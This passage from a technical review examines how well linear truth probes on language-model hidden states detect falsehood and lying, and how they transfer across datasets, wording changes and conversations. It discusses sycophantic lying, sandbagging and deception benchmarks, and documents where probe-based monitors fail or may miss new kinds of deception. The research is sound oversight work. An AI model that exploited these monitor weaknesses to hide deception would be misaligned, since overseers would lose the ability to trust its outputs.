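### Are true and false opposite directions?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions of the "true" and "false" probes. If the directions were exact opposites, their cosine similarity would be −1, but the measured values were less negative, particularly for sAwMIL. The effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the two directions fill, ranges from 1 if they lie on one line to 2 if they are at right angles. It was 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

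However, the way they trained the probes could produce this result even if true and false were exact opposites. Suppose the average hidden states of the three classes form a triangle with equal sides:

true = (1, 0), false = (−1, 0), neither = (0, 1.73)

True and false differ only in the first number, and the invented statements are off to one side. A difference-of-means probe for "true" subtracts the average of the other two classes, and the probe for "false" does the same:

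w_true = (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)

w_false = (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87)

cosine = (−2.25 + 0.75) / (2.25 + 0.75) = −0.5

Both directions point away from the invented statements, so they are no longer opposites. On the usual definition, a cosine of −0.5 gives an effective rank of 1.93. The exact match with sAwMIL is a coincidence, since sAwMIL's directions come from SVMs, but the same reasoning applies to any probe that separates one class from the other two. If the invented statements lay halfway between true and false, the cosine would be −1.

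The effective rank is therefore good evidence that the "neither" statements lie off the axis between true and false, but only weak evidence that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical. Bürger and colleagues' two directions, t_G and t_P, don't establish whether they are asymmetrical either, since neither is a separate direction for falsehood.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar names

Every "neither" statement contains made-up words, so the third class could represent unfamiliar spelling rather than missing knowledge. This is especially likely in the medical dataset, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed real drugs and diseases whose names did not appear in large text collections and invented names that should not appear in any. Word frequency alone might therefore separate "neither" from the other classes almost as well as a probe.

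Transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because invented cities, drugs and nouns all look unfamiliar. Obscure facts about real things provide a more useful check. Models with 3 billion parameters presumably haven't learned what every listed drug treats, so a probe that detects missing knowledge should sometimes label statements about these drugs "neither". But sAwMIL gave that label to no more than 2% of the true or false medical statements in any model. It mistook true statements for false ones or the reverse in 5–15% of cases, and abstained on 6–35%. The chat version of Gemma-7B had the most abstentions and some of the lowest scores.

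The "neither" probe therefore seems to detect invented names much better than gaps in knowledge, partly because every obscure but real fact in its training data is labeled true or false. The abstentions may be a better sign of what a model doesn't know, but they could also reflect a weak probe.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using facts that emerged after a model's training. This would be a good test because such statements can consist entirely of familiar words. They also note that their statements are in English, each relate only two things and use no negation except "not". They did not test larger or proprietary models, conversations with several turns, or non-linear probes.

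Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, expanded the third class with familiar statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which refers to a cartoon. They also generated new names with the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional names, so that the two groups would differ less in spelling.

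They then tested 21 models by changing which statements counted as true. In the baseline, a sAwMIL probe separated true statements from everything else. They retrained it with one group of "neither" statements relabelled as true, and counted how many genuinely true statements it stopped classifying as true. They ran a parallel test by prompting, placing 100 statements from the group before each question.

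Invented statements generally caused more true statements to lose the label "true" than fictional ones did. The difference was larger in the prompting test, where the share of true statements that lost the label often exceeded 50%. Dies and colleagues conclude that spelling and similar low-level features cannot fully explain the difference.

The result suggests that "neither" is not a uniform class, since familiar fiction and unknown names affect the boundary around "true" differently. But it does not directly test the objection about unfamiliar words. A direct test would be to train a "neither" probe only on invented names and check whether it also classifies the statement about Bikini Bottom as "neither".

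Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the three classes to build a graded measure. They count a statement as believed if "true" is the probe's most probable label, and as suspended if "neither" is. They pair each believed statement P with every other believed or suspended statement x and apply a probe to the text "Given x, P." The stability of P is the share of these pairs in which P's probability of being true stays above a threshold.

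Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a statement's probability alone explained a median of 39–47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the dataset. Among statements with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged the model, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Stability therefore provides information that a single truth score does not capture.

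However, the word "believed" is somewhat too strong here, because with three classes a statement can count as believed at a probability of 0.34 if the other two labels have 0.33 each. The threshold for stability is the lowest probability among the believed statements, so it can also be well below one half. If the "neither" class mainly detects invented names, "suspended belief" is a doubtful description of the statements in it.

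### Labels for entropy and toxicity

For semantic entropy and toxicity, the two classes usually come from splitting a continuous score at a threshold. This discards all differences within each class, and the amount of information lost depends on the threshold. If the score is normally distributed, splitting it at the median produces labels that correlate with it at 0.80 and preserve 64% of its variance. Putting only 10% of items in the positive class, roughly the toxic share of the Jigsaw comments, preserves 34%. Real entropy and toxicity scores are far from normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

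A regression probe, which predicts the score itself, avoids this loss. It is most useful when users need different thresholds or want to rank items by severity. But the extra detail in the labels may be mostly noise. Semantic entropy from ten samples is only an estimate, which may be why Kossen and colleagues saw no improvement in early trials with graded labels. If most scores are close to zero, differences among harmless texts can also account for much of the training error that a regression reduces.

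Using more than two classes helps when the categories call for different actions. For example, a system might correct a false statement but look up an unknown one. For accuracy probes, the natural third class is "declined to answer", which Orgad and colleagues left out of their data. Toxicity needs a different design because its categories overlap. In sAwMIL the three probabilities add up to one, so a comment could not score 0.9 for both insult and obscenity. It could if each category, such as each of the six labels in the Jigsaw data, had its own yes-or-no probe.

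| Type of label | Suitable use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | One decision at a fixed level | Ignores differences within each class |
| Graded score | Ranking, or several thresholds | Fits noise in the scores |
| Exclusive classes | True, false and unknown | Needs good examples of every class |
| Overlapping categories | Insult, threat and obscenity | Few examples of rare categories |

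The case for two classes is mostly practical. A monitor often has to either flag a text or let it through, and a finer label would not change that decision. AUROC applies directly to two classes, whereas the three-class Matthews coefficient depends on how common each class is, which is why it drops from 0.77 to 0.51 for the same imaginary probe. Logistic regression trained on two classes also gives a probability, so a user can choose a threshold later or treat the middle of the range as undecided.

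That works only if uncertain items fall in the middle, and the invented city statements often did not. A simple remedy is to train a two-class probe to separate true statements from all others, with unknown statements among the negative examples. Dies, Maynard and colleagues used this as their baseline. It is enough for a system that only needs to withhold unsupported claims, although its quality still depends on finding unknown statements that can't be recognized by their spelling.

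## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Most of the scores so far come from held-out items in the same dataset the probe was trained on. People who use a probe as a monitor will run it on questions unlike its training data, so they need to know how well it transfers to other datasets. Transfer is also the main evidence on whether a model has one representation of truth or several. A direction should work on any dataset if it represents something common to all true statements rather than a quirk of one dataset.

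### How to read a transfer grid

Researchers usually fit one probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset, which gives a grid of scores. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on science | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The fairest comparison is between probes in the same column, because they are tested on the same items. The trivia probe scores 0.85 on trivia and 0.75 on science, but even the probe trained on science scores only 0.78 on science. Only 0.03 of the 0.10 drop therefore comes from transfer, and the rest arises because the science questions are harder to classify.

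A probe trained on arithmetic scores 0.92 on arithmetic, so the trivia probe's 0.50 there doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information. The 0.30 is a reversal, like those on negated statements, and recognizing it in order to correct it requires labels from the new dataset. Averages can hide such reversals, since the mean of 0.30 and 0.70 is 0.50. Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC because it also depends on whether the threshold transfers.

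Researchers distinguish between two sizes of shift between the training and test data. A same-task shift changes the dataset but keeps the kind of question, for example from one trivia collection to another. A larger, cross-task shift also changes the kind of question, for example from trivia to multiple choice.

### One boundary or one per task

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a single boundary between correct and incorrect answers that works across very different tasks. They collected 49 datasets from 17 tasks, including paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and summarisation, and supplied the correct and incorrect answers themselves. Their probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat at the last token. The table shows average accuracy on eight test datasets from three tasks.

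| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the other 14 tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that probes trained on TruthfulQA, which score 82% and 77% on that dataset, lose 25 points on other datasets. Compared with probes trained with data from those datasets, they score 25 and 21 points lower. However, these figures come from a single training dataset, which is unusual because its false answers are popular misconceptions.

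Part of the loss may also come from the threshold. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, the difference-of-means probe and a fully fine-tuned model both scored exactly 50.98%, and on another, CoPA, both scored exactly 50.00%. Two classifiers this different would get identical scores if they both gave every item the same label. In that case, the probe's direction could still be useful on these datasets, and measuring AUROC would have shown whether it was.

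Training on 41 datasets closed 60% of the gap between the first and last rows for logistic regression, and 94% for the difference of means. Using more datasets mattered more than using more examples from each, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. Still, 70% accuracy is modest. At the best threshold, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 if the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 65%.

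GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several of the training datasets and for half of the test datasets, so some of this transfer could come from probes learning to recognise its style. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the probes also reached 77% and 83% on SciQ, whose wrong options come from the original exam questions.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but not to or from the biology and mathematics datasets.

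Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair for TriviaQA and NQ exceeded 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59), but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in the loss from transfer. Even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so directions that similar should not be called orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports directions closer to orthogonal for two sets of exam questions and TruthfulQA, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair has a cosine above 0.31, and most are below 0.17 in absolute value.

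Azizian and colleagues suggest that probes fail to transfer because the hidden states of different tasks form separate clusters. But separate clusters alone can't lower an AUROC. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in a dataset shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, without changing their order. A threshold chosen on another dataset would then be in the wrong place, but the ranking fails only if the difference between right and wrong answers points in a different direction in each cluster.

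In their more important experiment, they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. Performance still dropped substantially in every case, and a more complex probe that combined 16 small neural networks did no better. They also trained a probe on the seventh dataset's labels but restricted its direction to weighted sums of the other six datasets' directions. It did worse than an unrestricted probe, which shows that part of the seventh direction is specific to its task. The seven directions could still share another part.

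On an unseen task, a probe can accept far more wrong answers than intended. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the share of wrong answers accepted to 30%. Without special calibration, the probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile of test runs. A cautious method designed for multiple tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

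### From statements to questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested them on more complex statements and on questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" on every topic, although "or" was harder on three of them. Transfer to negated statements depended more on the model than on the type of probe. Probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B but on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

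Their standard of success is lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts. The test statements also combine facts from the training data, so they test the probe on a new sentence structure but not on new facts.

Applying a probe trained on statements to question answering is a harder test. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each TriviaQA question and kept the answers that such a probe classified as true.

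| | Share of all answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100% | 55.3% |
| Kept by the probe | 80.3% | 64.1% |
| Rejected by the probe | 19.7% | 19.6% |

The last row follows from the other two. The probe removed 35% of the wrong answers, but also 7% of the right ones. This is useful filtering for a probe that was not trained on any questions, though it missed almost two thirds of the wrong answers.

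On multiple-choice exam questions, the probes trained on statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the exam questions, so clean labels on simple facts may sometimes be more useful than labels from the target task. Wrong examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as correct ones, which suggests that the probes respond to the final answer, with the examples serving as context.

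The three studies disagree partly because they use different labels. Bao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues train on text whose truth doesn't depend on the model. Azizian and colleagues train probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, and such a probe can succeed partly by detecting which questions are easy. The signs that a trivia question is easy may not help predict whether the model will answer an arithmetic problem correctly. The probe can therefore fail to transfer even if the model represents the truth of trivia and arithmetic in the same way.

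### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the positive and negative findings. They propose that a model has truth directions ranging from one that works on all domains to others that work on just one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so its failure elsewhere doesn't rule out a general direction.

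They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example of a true or honest statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | A judgement of whether a described action is wrong |

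Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical set has 4,000 items from an existing dataset.

Two other datasets concern lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions on their own, then asked each again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. They paired each lie with a reply to the same question and biography, but with the user preferring the model's original answer.

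The expectation-inverted set puts ordinary true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. The rest of the collection consists of three existing benchmarks, which cover insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and lying in a role.

The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden states at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

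| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | The two lying sets | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About equal to the best single-domain probe |

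Transfer to the three benchmarks was selective. Probes from earlier studies also failed on the two lying sets.

The good transfer scores between truth types probably overstate slightly how well the probes generalize. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by their average transfer score on these same datasets. They also created some of the false statements by inserting "not" into true ones, as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", so a probe that detected only negation would do better than chance on several truth types.

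The 0.28, the lowest score in the table, is partly a result of the labels. The "lies" are true statements in the expectation-inverted set but false statements in the truth types, so a probe that learned to detect literal truth on the first would score below 0.5 on the second. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its score from 0.28 to 0.72, which means its direction contains a fair amount of information about literal truth.

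Sycophancy is a different problem because a sycophantic answer may not be a lie. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a professor of physics might have been persuaded, and then a truth probe should not flag its reply. Ying and colleagues found that the model gave in more often when it was less confident in its original answer, which is consistent with persuasion. But they got similar results when they restricted the set to confident answers and, in another version, to cases where the original answer was correct. This makes persuasion less likely but does not rule it out.

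### Why some pairs of probes transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly in this study. The definitional and empirical directions had a cosine near zero, although probes transferred between them with an AUROC of 0.99. This is because hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, fewer than 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions by Ying and colleagues' estimate. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without classifying anything differently.

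Ying and colleagues therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose that the directions are w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first number has a variance of 9 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is

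(9 − 1) / (√(9 + 1) · √(9 + 1)) = 0.8

The probes disagree about the second number, but it hardly varies, so they give similar scores.

Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was at least 0.96 for the weighted similarity and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary cosine.

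This fit is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The formula divides the covariance of those scores by the product of their standard deviations. One of the probes is trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores largely follow the labels. Any other probe whose scores correlate with them must also do well, so measuring this correlation is close to measuring the transfer itself.

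For the same reason, the formula cannot predict performance on a new domain. It requires hidden states from that domain and a probe trained on its labels, and anyone who has both can compute the AUROC directly. The formula is useful for interpretation because it shows that low ordinary cosines, such as those Azizian and colleagues and *Correctness Is a Direction* report, are weak evidence that a model represents correctness separately for each task. The measured losses in AUROC are much better evidence of this.

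### Before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the Llama-70B and Llama-8B base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The directions for truth and sycophancy were also more similar in the base models. They conclude that chat training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

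The difference in transfer is consistent across three Llama models, though even 0.74 is a weak score for a lie detector. But in two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is fitted. A change in geometry that accompanies sycophancy could also be a result of it rather than a cause.

### Does joint training reveal a common direction?

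The reconciliation rests mainly on the probe trained on all domains together. Since it does well everywhere, Ying and colleagues conclude that a domain-general direction exists and that single-domain probes fail to find it. But a joint probe can succeed even when two domains have nothing in common. Suppose that truth affects only the first number in domain A and only the second in domain B:

A: true = (1, 0), false = (−1, 0)

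B: true = (0, 1), false = (0, −1)

A probe trained on domain A has the direction (1, 0). It gives every statement in domain B a score of zero, for an AUROC of 0.5. Training on both domains gives the direction (1, 1), which classifies all four statements correctly. But this joint probe is the sum of two separate detectors, so it also gives a score of zero to every statement in a third domain where truth affects only a third number. Adding domains to the training set only adds more detectors.

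The results of Azizian and colleagues resemble this example. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did almost as well as seven probes each trained on one dataset, and so did a direction made by adding those seven probes' directions together. But probes trained on six datasets did poorly on the seventh. When Ying and colleagues discuss why their general direction was no use for steering, they mention that general directions may be sums of specific ones.

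They found further evidence by erasing information from the hidden states. First they trained a probe on all domains, projected out its direction, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed directions common to smaller groups of domains and trained a probe on each domain separately. These probes were accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others.

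Finding several general directions doesn't show that they are more than sums of domain-specific ones. If each domain has five directions of its own, adding the first from each domain gives one general direction, adding the second from each gives another, and so on. The evidence for domain-specific directions is stronger, because they still work in their own domain after the general ones are removed. It is less clear whether they represent truth, since a domain-specific direction could also come from a quirk in how Gemini worded that domain's false statements.

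A second erasure experiment removed everything that linearly predicts one truth type and retrained the probes. The probes for the other types still classified their own domain perfectly, but they transferred to some domains and failed on others. Transfer between two domains may fail, for example, because it relied only on something that both shared with the erased one. These results are good evidence against a single truth direction that is the only one every domain uses. Ying and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns, and in it most of the transfer came from directions common to three to six domains. However, the model penalises the total number of directions, so it favours explanations in which domains share them.

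The decisive test of a common direction is whether a probe works on a domain it was not trained on. There is good evidence for a common direction across different types of plain statement, because probes trained on one type work on the others. The evidence is mixed for correctness across tasks. Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on unseen tasks, but Azizian and colleagues found large losses in performance. For sycophancy and inverted expectations, joint training shows that one weighted sum can cover every domain in the training set, but a developer who had not thought of sycophancy would not have found that sum. Ying and colleagues recommend varied training data and warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

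### The best input changes with the test

For a monitor that must work on unfamiliar questions, the probe's input matters as much as its training data. Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs for accuracy probes, testing the probes on other datasets of the same kind (short answers, yes-or-no questions or multiple choice) and on datasets of a different kind. The first column below averages five models and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

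| Input to the linear probe | Same dataset | Same task, other dataset | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Spread of the hidden states across layers, plus entropy | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest next-token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
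| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Probes trained on raw hidden states or attention work almost as well on a new dataset for the same task, but they lose most of their predictive value on a new task. Performance hardly changes for probes trained on the measure of spread, which consists of only three numbers and so leaves little room to learn the peculiarities of one task. Small neural networks, which can learn more of those peculiarities, generally transferred worse than linear probes.

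A compact input does not guarantee that a probe will work on another dataset. With a single number as input, a probe learns little more than whether high values mean "correct" or "incorrect", and this can differ between datasets. That is how entropy can score below 0.5. One component of the spread measure averaged 0.53 on its own dataset but 0.72 on others of the same kind, which Srey and colleagues attribute to probes that learned the wrong sign from their training data. The ranking of inputs also changed considerably in Gemma-3-12B, so the advantage of any one input may not carry over to another model.

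### From benchmarks to open-ended text

Moving from one-line answers to paragraphs is a harder shift. Srey and colleagues trained linear probes on about 7,000 labelled answers pooled from their seven benchmarks, then applied the probes without further training to individual claims in longer texts. Three models wrote these texts, which were about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films.

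The probes kept some useful signal, but it was modest and uneven. In Qwen-3-8B, those with compact inputs were among the best methods on average. In Gemma and Llama, methods that need no labels were often as good or better. Some combinations of input and subject were close to chance. Results for Qwen-3-8B show how hard the problem is even for probes trained on long texts:

| Method | Labelled claims | Biographies | Average of eight other sets |
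|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 256 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Probe on spread across layers, plus entropy | 256 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | None | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Both probes were trained on biographies. The hidden-state probe is clearly the best method on biographies, but on the other datasets it does worse than an entropy score that needs no training. An organisation with labels for only one kind of text may therefore be better off not using a probe on other kinds.

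Labeling errors may account for some of the low scores. The language model that labeled the claims had reference texts only for the first set of biographies and relied on what it had learned in training for the rest. If it labels a false claim about an obscure book as true, a probe that correctly flags the claim is scored as wrong.

Srey and colleagues also ran the finished claims through a different model and applied probes to that model's hidden states. These probes were competitive with probes on the model that wrote the text, and occasionally did better. Probes can therefore check text from models whose hidden states are not available, and can succeed on a claim without relying on anything the writing model represented about its own reliability.

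## Changing the wording, the format or the speaker's role

Moving a probe to another dataset changes the facts, the wording and the difficulty at once, so a lower score can have several causes. A stress test keeps the facts and changes one feature of the presentation. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" might contain a typo, appear early in a long conversation, or be spoken by a character who believes it is false. The statement is true in each case, so a truth probe should still score it as true.

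Researchers either apply the original probe to the altered text, to test whether it still works, or fit a new probe on that text, to test whether the hidden states still differ between true and false statements. The original probe can fail where a new one succeeds, because the truth direction may change even though the hidden states still distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Typos, word order and translation

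In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted new probes on the altered text. They analysed more than 2,000 probes across four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset contains Azaria and Mitchell's statements, and the other three pair multiple-choice questions with possible answers. They compared linear probes, small neural networks and P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "correct" when prompted to judge the statement.

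| Alteration | Method | Effect on both probes (Llama-3.1-8B, simple statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five wrong, missing or extra characters | AUROC falls as perplexity rises |
| Punctuation noise | A stray mark every 25 characters, down to every five | The same |
| Reordered clauses | The word order of Yoda in *Star Wars* | The same |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish | AUROC falls more, though perplexity hardly changes |
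| Negation | A "not" that reverses the label | No change in either |

Perplexity is their measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The training text of the OLMo models is public, so Haller and colleagues could check the measure against it. Versions of the statements with word sequences that were more common in that text had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69).

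On the original simple statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC fell as the text became less familiar, and the same happened on the other three datasets and in most of the other models.

The size of the decline is harder to state, because Haller and colleagues report "standardized" slopes of AUROC against perplexity that reach −5.30. With a single predictor, a standardized slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1. The figures may be percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. In that case, the slope of −0.43 for the 8-billion-parameter model's neural-network probe would mean that AUROC falls by about four points for every ten-unit rise in perplexity.

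If so, the slopes are a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models both lose ten points on the same altered statements, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in the smaller model and from 10 to 20 in the larger one. The slopes would be −0.25 and −1. Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B (−1.53), and this effect could explain some of it. It can't explain all of it, because P(True) declined less steeply in that model than in the 8-billion-parameter model (−0.37 against −0.64).

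The same problem affects their finding that familiar topics are not represented more robustly than unfamiliar ones. Questions on professional medicine have a perplexity of 5 and a slope of −2.25, while those on electrical engineering have a perplexity of 19 and a slope of −0.20. The Gemma models' nearly flat slopes are also ambiguous, because a probe that scores 0.5 on every version has a slope of zero.

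### Brittle knowledge or unreadable text

Haller and colleagues train every probe on the kind of text it has to classify, so they attribute the decline to the model's representations rather than to a mismatched probe. The distinction matters for negated statements, on which Levinstein and Herrmann's fixed classifiers fell below chance but newly fitted probes do as well as on the original statements.

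With typos and stray punctuation, however, the model may still encode the fact but fail to parse the sentence. P(True) also fell on the altered text, as one would expect if the model had trouble parsing it. Some typos may even make a true statement false, as one wrong character can in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1".

Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on exam questions that the model answers correctly, and the decline was about as steep. But they selected those questions using the model's answers to the original wording, so this doesn't show that it understood the altered versions. A better check would be to have the model restore the original sentence, and to keep only the cases where it succeeds. They also chose each probe's layer using the original text, so if the truth signal moved to another layer, it would appear to be lost.

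Paraphrases avoid the problem of damaged text, but the evidence on them is mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* tested a fixed accuracy probe on unseen questions whose answers had new openings, such as "To be precise", and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.926. The new openings are a mild change, because the answer itself keeps its wording.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' hidden states apart. The probes were nearly perfect, and in four of the models they worked almost as well on exam questions, but their accuracy fell to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions. This is odd, because a probe that depends on the wording of its training questions should not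 work on entirely different ones. A control experiment showed that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the hidden states whatever the training data contain, so the probes may partly have detected differences between the copies that were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

### A false claim earlier in the conversation

In a chat, other text often follows a false claim. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, built conversations from 5,202 true and false statements. The assistant's claim comes last in three short formats and is followed by small talk in the longer versions. The probes used the last hidden state of each of two 8-billion-parameter models, and each test used a topic absent from training.

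Probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones, and training on a short conversation instead did not help. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens first subtracted the mean hidden state of every topic and format, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the poor results. This subtraction also makes the test easier than real use, where a monitor may have only one conversation and no mean to subtract.

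They addressed this by ending every conversation with the same request to consider whether it contains truth or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations in all three formats, but slightly reduced accuracy between some short ones. A request to count letters also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving every text the same ending, and the rest presumably from directing the model's attention back to the claim. The result fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that an instruction to judge correctness changes the truth direction.

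If a user knows which sentence to check, reading the hidden state at the end of that sentence would avoid the small talk. Orgad and colleagues did something similar by reading the hidden state at the exact answer.

### When the conversation changes the expected answer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what happens when earlier turns make a false answer appropriate. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the word "Yes" or "No" after a factual question, and measured a margin:

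margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

The factual answer to "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" is "No". If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the score for "No" changes to −1 and the score for "Yes" to 2, the question subtracts 3.

The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on other science questions became negative, so the probe had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data but kept the labels factually correct.

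The improved probe failed in a different way when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which an AI gradually claims to be conscious, and another in which it describes the power of chakras and calls itself a god. The probe's margins on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those on questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Gemma had not written either script, so the reversal doesn't depend on the model having made the claims itself. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

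Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report much more stable truth scores in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and scored claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that the aether transmits light. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

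| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim when challenged | Uses it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable, because its truth score concerns the denial or praise of historical atrocities rather than outdated science. Still, longer character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the rise in truth score. A probe's truth score for a claim evidently does not always match how firmly the model defends it.

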